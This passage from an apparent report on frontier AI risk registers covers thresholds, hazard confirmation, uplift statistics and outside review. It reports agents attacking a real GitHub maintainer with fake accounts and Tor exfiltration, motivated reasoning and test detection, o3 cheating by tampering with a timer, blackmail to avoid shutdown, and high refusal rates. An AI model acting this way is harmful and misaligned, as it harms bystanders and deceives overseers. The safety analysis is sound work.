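The leaflet provides a baseline, without which the team would know that people changed their minds but not whether the model added anything to what campaigns already do. The second indicator addresses OpenAI's point that some manipulation only shows up in use. The early review is needed because memory would let a model return to the same voter day after day, so the October trial results would no longer reflect what the product can do.

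A register can routinely mark a hazard "severity disputed", so the next reader knows what the disagreement is about. That status would be awkward in a published framework, which has to either include a hazard or leave it out.

### Indicators and owners

In risk management, a key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for a risk. Campos and colleagues pair each one with a key control indicator, which measures whether the safeguards are good enough. The company first decides how much risk it will tolerate, then sets a threshold for each indicator so that the remaining risk stays within that limit. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its threshold too.

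The rule in the persuasion entry might be that once the model is twice as persuasive as a leaflet, the company's monitoring must catch 95 of every 100 test campaigns before any of them reaches a thousand people. If the monitoring catches only 80, the company must improve it or hold the model back. Without a rule like this, the team would have to argue about what is good enough in the week of the launch, when everyone wants to go ahead.

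Indicators can mislead because they measure something near the risk, not the risk itself. A model can score well on a persuasion trial with paid volunteers and still fail to persuade anyone who is free to leave the conversation. If the testers set the model up badly, it can also score poorly despite being persuasive in real use. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, and has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule out that it was.

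A threshold also has to trigger early enough to be useful. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels because a model might otherwise cross a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level. If they find that it is still far away and the risk remains acceptable, the company may move the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the threshold was too sensitive, but a company could also do it to avoid an inconvenient alert, so the register should record who moved the threshold and why.

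Campos and colleagues want every significant risk to have an owner, and other people in the company to challenge the owner's judgement and audit the work. The separation matters because an owner who reports that a hazard is getting worse is also reporting bad news about their own safeguards.

The published frameworks mostly assign responsibility for the whole process. At Meta, the Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the risk assessments under the Chief AI Officer, and either can approve a deployment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy and signs off Risk Reports with the chief executive. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and a Board committee oversees them. These frameworks specify who decides whether to release a model, but not who would notice that a persuasion trial, for example, hadn't been repeated for four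 months.

### How hazards move up, change or drop off

A hazard can move up the register as people learn to measure it. OpenAI's research categories hold hazards that may move up in this way. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews of each category and considers whether to recommend a change. For autonomous replication, where a model keeps itself running and acquires resources, the planned response is to make it a tracked category.

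A hazard can also move from the tracked list to the research list even when the danger hasn't shrunk. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons this way in April 2025. It cited physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, and said that nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting. A nuclear weapon would easily pass the severity test, so being on the research list doesn't mean that a hazard is less dangerous.

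Redefinition is the hardest change to judge, and Anthropic's policy provides several examples from 2026. The February version described one threshold, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, as compressing two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive, and it chose the first meaning. The two differ because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress.

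Doubling the pace of progress also more than doubles a year's gain, because progress compounds. In the policy's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and their methods become three times as efficient, which multiplies the effective scale of training by nine. Making two years of such progress in one year would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81.

In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to follow the threat model more closely. The earlier version, introduced in March 2025, covered models that substantially boost the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. A model now meets the threshold if it can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. This excludes models that only speed up such a team's routine work, which the earlier version might have covered.

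The July revision dealt with a subtler problem in the research threshold. Suppose progress would have slowed to a third of its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the usual pace. AI is then responsible for most of the progress, yet an outside observer sees nothing unusual. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and a steady trend may simply continue. The policy now sets the required rate of progress at twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen over an extended period without significant help from AI. A company could depend heavily on AI researchers without reaching that rate, although it might still meet the threshold's other condition, that models could replace the whole research staff at a competitive cost.

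Each of these changes has a sensible explanation, but when a company rewrites a threshold that its models are approaching, outsiders can't easily tell whether the new definition is better or just more convenient. In February 2026 Anthropic had reported that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the research threshold then in force, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

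Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online, with reasons for each change and, for most versions, a marked-up comparison. Even so, its two accounts of the April revision don't quite match. On its public update page, Anthropic says neither of that month's edits significantly changed the substance, but in the policy's own changelog it acknowledges "some substantive changes" to how the threshold works. Whoever keeps a register could settle such doubts by saving the old wording and scoring the current model against both versions. If the model is below both thresholds, the rewrite has made no practical difference yet.

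Entries that a company drops are also worth keeping, along with the reason for dropping them and a condition for reopening them. The next team then doesn't have to start from nothing, and someone can notice when the reason stops being true. When OpenAI dropped persuasion, for example, the condition might have been a trial in which a model clearly outperformed human campaigners.

### Whether a list narrows the search

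Critics worry that people who work from a list of hazards mostly find the hazards on it. Developers hire specialists in the listed areas and build tests for those areas. Their reports then consist mostly of results from those tests, so the listed areas come to look like the whole problem. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly out of a related concern that such tests might miss emerging risks.

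Borrowing between companies makes this worse. OpenAI drew on Meta's criteria, xAI's definition of manipulation matches Google DeepMind's, and the EU Code has led several companies towards the same four headings. Agreement among the lists is so weak as evidence that they are complete because if one company's analysts overlooked something, the others may have overlooked it for the same reason.

Register entries also go out of date. A hazard correctly rated "low" for one model can keep that rating through two more releases because nobody has reassessed it. The outdated rating then does more harm than a blank entry would, because people stop asking about the hazard.

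The usual argument for a register is that nobody takes responsibility for a hazard that isn't listed. OpenAI's experience before the Hugging Face break-in offers some support for this. One team noticed the agents' message board in May, but the people handling the July outage missed its significance. If the board had been in a register with a named owner, that person might have connected it to the outage.

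But the same case shows that listing a hazard doesn't ensure that staff will act on it. More than a year earlier, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had warned that models able to get around safeguards such as sandboxing, which keeps a program in an isolated environment, could compromise the company's ability to track all its other risks. It also had "undermining safeguards" on its research list. Staff still let the test run after the June alert. OpenAI's later rule for severe alerts added an indicator and a person who has to respond to it, both of which the list had lacked.

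Developers can reduce the narrowing effect by adding a place in the register for findings that fit no category and assigning someone to investigate each one by a set date. They can make ratings expire, so that a hazard's rating returns to "unknown" if nobody reviews it in time. They can also have some open-ended testers work without seeing the register.

All of this takes staff time, and if a register had a thousand entries, the people assigned to them would not actually keep track of them. A company can keep the work manageable if adding an entry takes ten minutes and only the entries that pass a first check get a full set of tests. The worry that a list narrows attention applies mainly to the short published lists, which leave out hazards that somebody has noticed but can't yet explain.

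## Confirming that a hazard is real

People may mean different things when they mark a register entry as "confirmed". Suppose a tester reads a letter in which the new model has imitated a hospital director perfectly, and marks the hazard as confirmed. A colleague objects that no accounts clerk has ever fallen for such a letter. Both may be right, because the tester is judging what the model can write and the colleague is judging whether it has deceived anyone.

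Confirmation is the work of finding out whether a reported hazard is real and how far it extends. It involves four questions:

- Did the behaviour occur? The model might have found a real letter from the director in its files and copied it.
- Does it recur? The model might succeed once in fifty attempts, or only with this director.
- Does it hold outside the test? A clerk who can telephone the director is harder to fool than an automated judge.
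- Does it raise the chance of harm beyond what people can already do? A patient fraudster can imitate a letter without any model.

A hazard can pass some of these checks and fail others. For example, a model may forge letters reliably but no better than an old, free model does. A single event can still justify stopping a test if it was serious enough. A register is therefore more useful if it records the result of each of the four checks separately.

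### Checking the event and repeating it

Testers start by reading the full record of what the model did, because a high score can come from something other than the capability being tested. A model that cheats, for example, looks more capable than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

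Replicating a result means running the same test again, and the number of runs needed depends on how often the model succeeds. In the spring of 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. At that success rate, a tester who made one attempt would have a 70% chance of seeing the model fail, and one who made three would have a 34% chance of seeing only failures. Even ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the rate, since 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

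Repeating a test exactly also repeats its mistakes, so testers vary the conditions. They can reword the instructions, use a different judge or change the surrounding software, preferably one thing at a time. They also need a control condition, a version of the test without the suspected cause. For example, testers may suspect that asking a model to imitate someone leads it to write forged payment orders. If the model writes them just as often without that request, the request isn't the cause.

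AISI researchers complained in 2025 that many studies of scheming (a model secretly working against its users or developers) lacked hypotheses and control conditions and relied on anecdotes. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* cites an Anthropic study in which models threatened to expose a fictional employee's affair to avoid being shut down. The study's researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept closing off the models' other options until the models resorted to it. Aengus Lynch, the lead author, defended this as a deliberate demonstration of what the risks look like. Such a demonstration is a good reason to open a register entry, but it can't establish how often the behaviour would occur unprovoked.

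### Comparing people with and without the model

Testers have to compare a model with a baseline to find out whether it adds to the danger, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common ways to do this. The cheapest is to compare the new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. Testers can also check whether the model has one specific skill that people currently lack and need to cause the harm, as in Meta's analysis of long scams. The most direct and expensive way is to simulate a large part of the threat and have people attempt it with and without the model.

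A human baseline shows how well people do on the same task. AISI estimates that its 32-step attack would take human experts about 20 hours, which gives a sense of how much skilled labour the model could replace. The estimate doesn't show what a beginner could achieve with the model's help.

An uplift study measures that directly. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give one group the model and the other only ordinary tools such as a search engine, and compare their results. For the hospital fraud, 200 volunteers might try to persuade a mock accounts office to release a pretend payment. Suppose that 20 of the 100 without the model succeed, and 32 of the 100 with it. The uplift is then 12 percentage points, and the success rate with the model is 1.6 times as high.

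With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from just below zero to about 24 percentage points, so the study would be compatible with both no uplift and a doubling of the fraudsters' success. Groups of 400 with the same success rates would narrow the interval to between about 6 and 18 points. Small uplift studies that find "no significant effect" therefore provide little reassurance, particularly when the harm is so severe that even a few points matter.

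The result also depends on who takes part and what the comparison group may use. Volunteers who have never worked in an office may gain more from the model than experienced fraudsters do. The new model's uplift will be smaller if the comparison group has last year's model than if it has only a search engine.

Volunteers can't attempt to make a real biological weapon, so they carry out harmless substitutes for the steps involved. The Frontier Model Forum describes such a study as giving novices a simulated core sequence of steps and measuring how much the model raises their success rate. Those who succeed would still face other obstacles outside the laboratory, and more time might have let others succeed.

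### What one positive result is worth

How much should a positive test result change a developer's mind? Suppose 5% of the candidate hazards that staff report are real, and a test flags 80% of the real ones and 10% of the others.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate hazards are real, and a test flags 40 of those and 95 of the other 950. A flagged candidate then has about a 30% chance of being real (40 out of 135). Most of the flags are false because the candidates that aren't real far outnumber the ones that are.

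The developer then puts the 135 through a second test with the same error rates. If the two tests' errors are independent, the second test flags, on average, 32 of the 40 real hazards and 9.5 of the 95 others. The probability that a hazard flagged by both tests is real rises to 32 in 41.5, or about 77%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds. Each independent positive result multiplies the odds that the hazard is real by 80/10, or 8. The odds start at 1 to 19, rise to 8 to 19 after one positive result, and reach 64 to 19 after two.

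Suppose the second test shares the first one's flaws, perhaps because both use the same judge model, which rates any fluent letter as a convincing forgery. In the extreme case, the second test flags the same 135 candidates, and the probability stays near 30% however many times the developer repeats the test. Staff who see two positive results will feel more confident even though they have learned nothing from the second. To get independent evidence, they have to change the part of the test most likely to be wrong, for instance by replacing the judge model with real accounts clerks.

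The probability that a hazard is real after a test also depends on the probability before it, which a developer can usually only guess. If specialists already thought the hazard was 50% likely to be real, one positive result would raise that to about 89%.

A developer can act before the probability reaches 77%. A 30% chance that a model has an ability that could kill thousands of people is a good reason to restrict access while the next test runs, even if it is too low to justify announcing the hazard as a fact. For a nuisance, such as a slightly better way to write junk mail, a 30% chance might justify only another test.

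### What a clean result is worth

Negative results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to get the best performance out of a model. The test above gives a negative result for 865 of the 1,000 candidates, and 10 of those are real hazards. A negative result therefore lowers the probability that a candidate is real from 5% to about 1.2%.

If the testers set the model up badly, the test might catch only 30% of real hazards. Then 35 of the 890 candidates with clean results are real, so a candidate with a clean result still has about a 3.9% chance of being real. The developer has learned little from the test, although its report may look the same as one from the stronger test.

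Tight limits on computing power are a common cause of weak elicitation. AISI found that raising the usual limits changes both how capable agents appear and how quickly the frontier seems to advance. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview's performance on the simulated company network was still improving when it reached the budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A result from a smaller budget, though accurate for that budget, would have been misleading about what a patient attacker could do.

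A model can also fail a test before it reaches the part that measures the skill in question. Mythos Preview failed a simulated attack on industrial control equipment of the kind that power plants use, but it got stuck on the ordinary office network that it had to get through first. So AISI didn't conclude that the model would fail on the equipment itself. Testers could find out by starting the model past the office network.

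Refusals can hide a model's capabilities. If a model declines every question about weapons, its low score reflects its safeguards, and it may give correct answers to someone who gets past them. Testers therefore often use versions with fewer safeguards. A model may also perform below its ability when it recognises a test, and removing safeguards won't fix that.

Even with strong elicitation, a test result may not hold in the real world. AISI's simulated company had no staff defending its network and no security software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The test showed that the model could carry out a long attack, but not whether it could do so against a well-defended company.

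### The weaknesses in internet cryptography

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in cryptographic methods that help secure the internet. The public has almost no way to check this hazard. The weaknesses are as old as the methods because they lie in the mathematics, not in any particular piece of software. They don't affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that the US standards agency NIST approved to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

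The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The government mentioned the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December and called for a faster move to the post-quantum standards. Neither company sees an immediate threat to the public, but both have brought forward their own move, previously several years away, to the first half of 2027. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

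Two hazards need confirming here, the weaknesses themselves and the models' ability to find weaknesses of this kind. The weaknesses are easier to confirm because mathematicians can check each step of a complete argument, however many attempts the model needed to find it. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. This adds more independent evidence if the agency's own mathematicians worked through the argument than if they accepted their American colleagues' conclusion.

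The models' ability is harder to establish. Successes at two companies with different models are better evidence than two successes at one company, because the staff and test methods were probably different. But the statement leaves out whether the companies found the same weakness, how many attempts they needed, and how much of the work the researchers did themselves. Those details would help other developers judge whether their next model will be able to do the same.

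It's also unclear how much the discovery adds to what attackers can already do. An attack that needs a year on the world's largest computers is a different hazard from one that runs on a laptop. "No immediate threat" could mean that the attack needs a lot of computing power, or that it needs little and nobody else is thought to know it.

Outsiders can at least watch how the companies behave. Browsers and websites negotiate an encryption method when they connect, so anyone can see which methods a public server accepts. If the companies' servers still rely on older methods in late 2027, observers will have reason to doubt the urgency. A change would show that the companies believed their own warning, which is some evidence that it was right. It wouldn't reveal anything about internal systems or which algorithm was weak.

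### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Four months earlier, AISI had disclosed much more about a hazard in its own testing. It had measured the hacking ability of seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July 2026, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

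To measure the most the models could do, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. This strong elicitation meant the agents could reach real people. AISI had judged this acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit the judgement quickly enough.

Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes the worst case. After its first attempts failed, Mythos 5 noticed that a machine on the simulated network kept connecting to GitHub, a platform where programmers share code. It wrongly assumed that a stranger's project there was part of the exercise and tried to slip malicious code into it. When the project's maintainer objected, the model created fake accounts to press for approval, but the maintainer refused again. AISI's security team found out on 28 July, when it noticed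 data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour.

The logs confirmed that the behaviour had occurred. It was less clear whether it would recur, because the nine runs were not independent. One agent had left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity. In some runs, a mistake in the task instructions had also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, although agents misbehaved in other runs where they had what they needed.

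The software developer Willison (2026) described the episode as AISI accidentally attacking other companies with the models' safety filters turned off. This description emphasises the tester's role, and AISI accepted that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. To find out how much of the behaviour was due to the model, somebody had to repeat the episode under different conditions.

### Replaying the attack

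AISI and Anthropic each did this, and both published their results on 23 October. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. For AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

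Anthropic replayed the incident from its own copy of the transcript, with warnings at different points. Mythos 5 continued from an edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access generated a realistic response to each action the model tried, so nothing reached the real maintainer. The team ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to 16, and did the same with other models.

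| Change | Replayed by | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| 16 clarifications just before it submitted the code | Järviniemi and colleagues | Continued attacking in all 25 replays |
| The same, plus a section telling it not to attack | Järviniemi and colleagues | Continued in 3 of 25 |
| A warning about harm to real people before the attack began | Anthropic, as reported by Infobae | Started the attack in 13% of replays, down from 83% |
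| None, with the attack already under way | Anthropic, as reported by Infobae | Stopped in 2% |
| Explicit evidence of real people, with the attack under way | Anthropic, as reported by Infobae | Stopped in 5% |

The two teams seem to disagree about whether warnings work, probably because of timing. AISI's replays began after Mythos 5 had chosen its target and taken some steps against the maintainer, while Anthropic's most effective warning came before the attack. After several steps, the model treated its own progress notes as evidence that the plan was sound, an effect Anthropic calls "momentum". Either team would have reached a simpler but less accurate conclusion if it had tested only one starting point.

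The samples are small but large enough to support the main finding. If Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 replays, its true rate under those conditions is very probably above 89%. The rate after an explicit instruction not to attack is much less certain, between about 3% and 31%.

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model directly whether continuing would harm a real person. After about four clarifications, it usually said that it would and that the attack was out of scope, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models they compared frequently did the same. The size of this gap between what models said and what they did depended on the wording of the question, and only three models showed a clear gap when asked just whether the maintainer was real. A developer that interviews a model to confirm a propensity could therefore get a reassuring answer that doesn't predict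 what the model will do.

When Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated, its reasons were often bad. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake world, although the model had come out in June 2026. Every invalid reason the team found supported the conclusion that let the task continue. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning" and suspects that training rewarded conclusions that helped the model finish its tasks, but it doesn't have enough information about the training to test that explanation.

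To see whether the problem extended beyond one incident, the team built 100 new simulated scenarios in which an agent has a hacking task and a chance to attack someone outside that task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1% or less for the other four models. Before release, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, so its tests had missed a large difference. Part of the gap may come from the new test, because Opus 4.8 ran out of room in its memory in 153 of 200 runs and might have attacked more often if it could have worked longer.

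### What the replays leave open

Newer Anthropic models did far better. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models started the attack in 0% to 13% of Anthropic's replays. But the newer models in AISI's scenarios also suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't separate better behaviour from better detection of tests. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra might have attacked less in a real network, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

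This matters less for Mythos 5, because its first attack reached real people and its output mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of the simulated runs. Still, all of this evidence comes from hacking exercises. AISI has no clear indication of similar behaviour in ordinary use, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its general-release models would have blocked the attack immediately.

That is a reasonable claim about the product, but the model's reasoning could defeat other defences. One of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident because Mythos 5's invalid reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Models also sometimes conclude during real work that they are in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that this happened in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

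A suitable baseline for added harm here would be how often human security testers with the same assignment attack a stranger's project. An uplift study would be less suitable because it would measure how much a model helps the people who already plant malicious code in shared software, and in July nobody wanted the attack. AISI compared the models only with one another. The rate for professionals is presumably close to zero, and if so, even the 7% rate for GPT-5.6 Sol would be a serious hazard in an agent that companies run thousands of times.

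### Secrecy and verification

AISI could publish its sample sizes, its edited summaries and a catalogue of the model's bad arguments because none of these would help an attacker much. It redacted details that might identify the people involved. Another laboratory with access to the same models could build a similar test to check whether AISI was wrong, but outsiders cannot check the cryptographic finding this way.

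The case for that secrecy is strong. Organisations need years to replace an encryption method, and until they finish, a published attack would help criminals and hostile governments more than defenders. Someone who has recorded encrypted messages could also use the attack to read them later, and nothing could be done to protect those messages. Even announcing the attack without details carries some risk, because rivals would learn that the search is worth the effort.

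Banks, hospitals and governments are being asked to spend heavily on the word of two companies that benefit when people believe their models are powerful. Both companies defend their research by arguing that cryptographic systems become trustworthy by surviving repeated attempts to break them. Claims to have broken a system need the same testing, because a few people who all want a result to be true can miss an error for a long time.

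The companies also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument supports their decision to look for weaknesses, but it also implies that withholding the methods they find only delays adversaries. How much that delay helps depends on how quickly everyone else switches away from the vulnerable systems.

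Some checks would reveal little about the attack. The companies could publish a digital fingerprint of their written proof now and the proof itself later, so anyone could confirm they had not altered it in between. They could also decrypt a test message that outsiders had encrypted. This would be far more convincing, but it would work only if the attack is already practical, and it would show adversaries which algorithm to study. A zero-knowledge proof, a technique Goldwasser helped invent, lets someone demonstrate that they know a solution without revealing it, though building one for a new mathematical attack could be difficult.

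Withholding the methods seems right while the affected algorithms are still in wide use. But disclosing how many outside mathematicians had checked the argument, or how much of it the models had produced, would probably not help an attacker. The joint statement also sets no date or condition for publishing the methods. The companies could promise to release them once critical systems have switched to other algorithms, so that other cryptographers could test the claim without putting those systems at risk.

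## Review by outside experts and rival developers

Without external review of the evidence, everyone else has to take a developer's word that a hazard is real or has been ruled out. Reviewers can look at three things.

Outside reviewers can test the model. In the hospital fraud, they would have the model forge letters and count how many clerks believed them. They can also check the developer's reasoning, such as its argument that the fraud won't spread because hospitals are changing their payment rules. Or they can audit whether the company followed its own procedure. An auditor would check whether the owner of the register entry carried out the review due on 1 March, but the company could pass the audit even if that review reached the wrong conclusion.

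Anthropic has promised to commission a third party about once a year to check whether it kept its policy's main procedural commitments. The audit will not assess whether the outcomes were good. Most other outside reviews examine the model or the developer's reasoning.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic thinks reviewers of frontier models need the expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. Actual arrangements differ on all four, and on who picks the reviewer, how much time the reviewer gets, and what the company may remove from the published version.

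### Testing by outside evaluators and governments

Appendix 3.5 of the *Code of Practice* requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. Signatories are exempt if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a model already assessed, or if they looked for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any who qualified. In the second case, they may still release the model, but they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether its risks are acceptable.

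To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models, and secure ways of handling information. They must also agree to protect any trade secrets they see. Few organisations meet all these conditions, so signatories may use the second exemption more often than the Code's drafters hoped.

Evaluators who qualify should get roughly what the company's own testers get. That can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, information about its training data, and enough computing power to repeat long tests. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The Code also forbids signatories from storing or analysing the evaluators' test runs without permission. Otherwise a developer could collect the questions and train its next model to do well on them.

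Evaluators have had to work faster than that. In April 2025, before the Code existed, METR had three weeks, or about 15 business days, to test OpenAI's o3. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* reports that METR caught the model cheating in 1–2% of its attempts. In one case, o3 tampered with the clock timing its program. METR thought more effort would have led the model to perform better, and TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* describes METR's concern about the short schedule. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

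Government institutes also test models before and after release. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's experts at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit the flaws, and a reviewer with less time might have stopped there. After further analysis, the experts built an attack that worked about half the time. Building it required knowledge of both ordinary computer security and AI agents.

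OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. AISI tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse, using OpenAI's internal policy documents and versions of the models with some protections removed. They met weekly, and AISI sent more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Unlike a single visit, regular contact gives testers a chance to try the repaired version.

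Government testers don't need a developer's money, and they bring knowledge of national security that private evaluators may lack. But they depend on the developer's consent as long as testing agreements are voluntary.

### Testing by rivals

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's publicly released models and published the results (OpenAI, August 2025). Both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models so that the tests could run.

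When OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on questions meant to provoke false statements, the models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. They therefore made fewer errors than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but were less useful. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in simulated high-stakes situations, often with long conversations. VentureBeat reports that o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason at length before answering, were more willing to help with misuse.

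Anthropic had no commercial reason to announce that a competitor's model had outperformed its own, so that result is easier to believe than the opposite one would have been. The company also said that rivals should compare findings because there are too many ways to design such scenarios for any one team to explore them all. A developer may have trained its model, deliberately or not, to do well on the kinds of tests its own staff think of. The model is less likely to have been trained to do well on a rival's tests.

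Rivals also have a conflict of interest. They might exaggerate a competitor's faults, or understate them because the competitor will be testing them next. The two companies that tested each other's models in 2025 used models that were already public, so their findings could not have delayed a release. Neither company checked the other's reasoning about risk.

Developers can also warn each other in private. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Private sharing is most useful when the details are themselves dangerous, as with the weaknesses in internet cryptography. However, outsiders cannot check the information, and each company decides what to pass on. A public announcement can also alert rivals, as OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in did.

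### Checking the developer's argument

Anthropic's policy requires external review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if the redactions keep a reader from meaningfully judging whether its conclusions are right. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the Board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report meets this description. The Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors, can also ask for a review of any report.

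Whether a model has crossed the research threshold is one of the hardest judgements in a Risk Report, but the rule does not require Anthropic to have that judgement reviewed. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that the model falls short, it also escapes the review that the rule would otherwise require. The Trust's power to request a review is the main protection against this.

Anthropic consults its Board about reviewers and needs the Trust's approval. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also must not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. The policy warns against teams whose income, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. On a literal reading, a firm that earns most of its income from AI developers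 could still qualify.

Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the Board and the Trust do, with almost nothing removed beyond what the law requires. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including whether they think its redactions were reasonable. The company may already have acted on the report by then, but it says it is working towards having the review finished before the Board and the Trust consider the report.

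METR has done most of this work so far, starting in 2025 with a review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage. METR (2025) found the redactions in that report justified on balance, and Anthropic and METR revised the report and the review several times as they exchanged comments. For the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed both Anthropic's February version and a revised version it received in March, so readers can see what changed. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

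The clearest disagreement came in May 2026, over Anthropic's February Risk Report, which had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that they could no longer show its limits, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

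METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that an employee who chose this answer might have meant anything from 0% to nearly 50%. Five of the 16 participants had first chosen a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also worried that contacting only the people with alarming answers could bias the results in one direction, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case.

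METR also had a broader objection to the argument. Research could speed up enormously, and could create many of the same dangers, without being fully automated. This could happen if AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the research direction. Showing that a model can't replace researchers entirely doesn't rule this out.

Even so, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, though it judged that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. METR relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating an important field. It expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the survey, and published a second version of its review that assumed the correction.

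This exchange took nine weeks, from 6 March to 8 May. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it asked for no redactions. METR has since reviewed two sections of the August 2026 report.

A review of one company's report can't show how that company compares with others. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

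### Working inside the company

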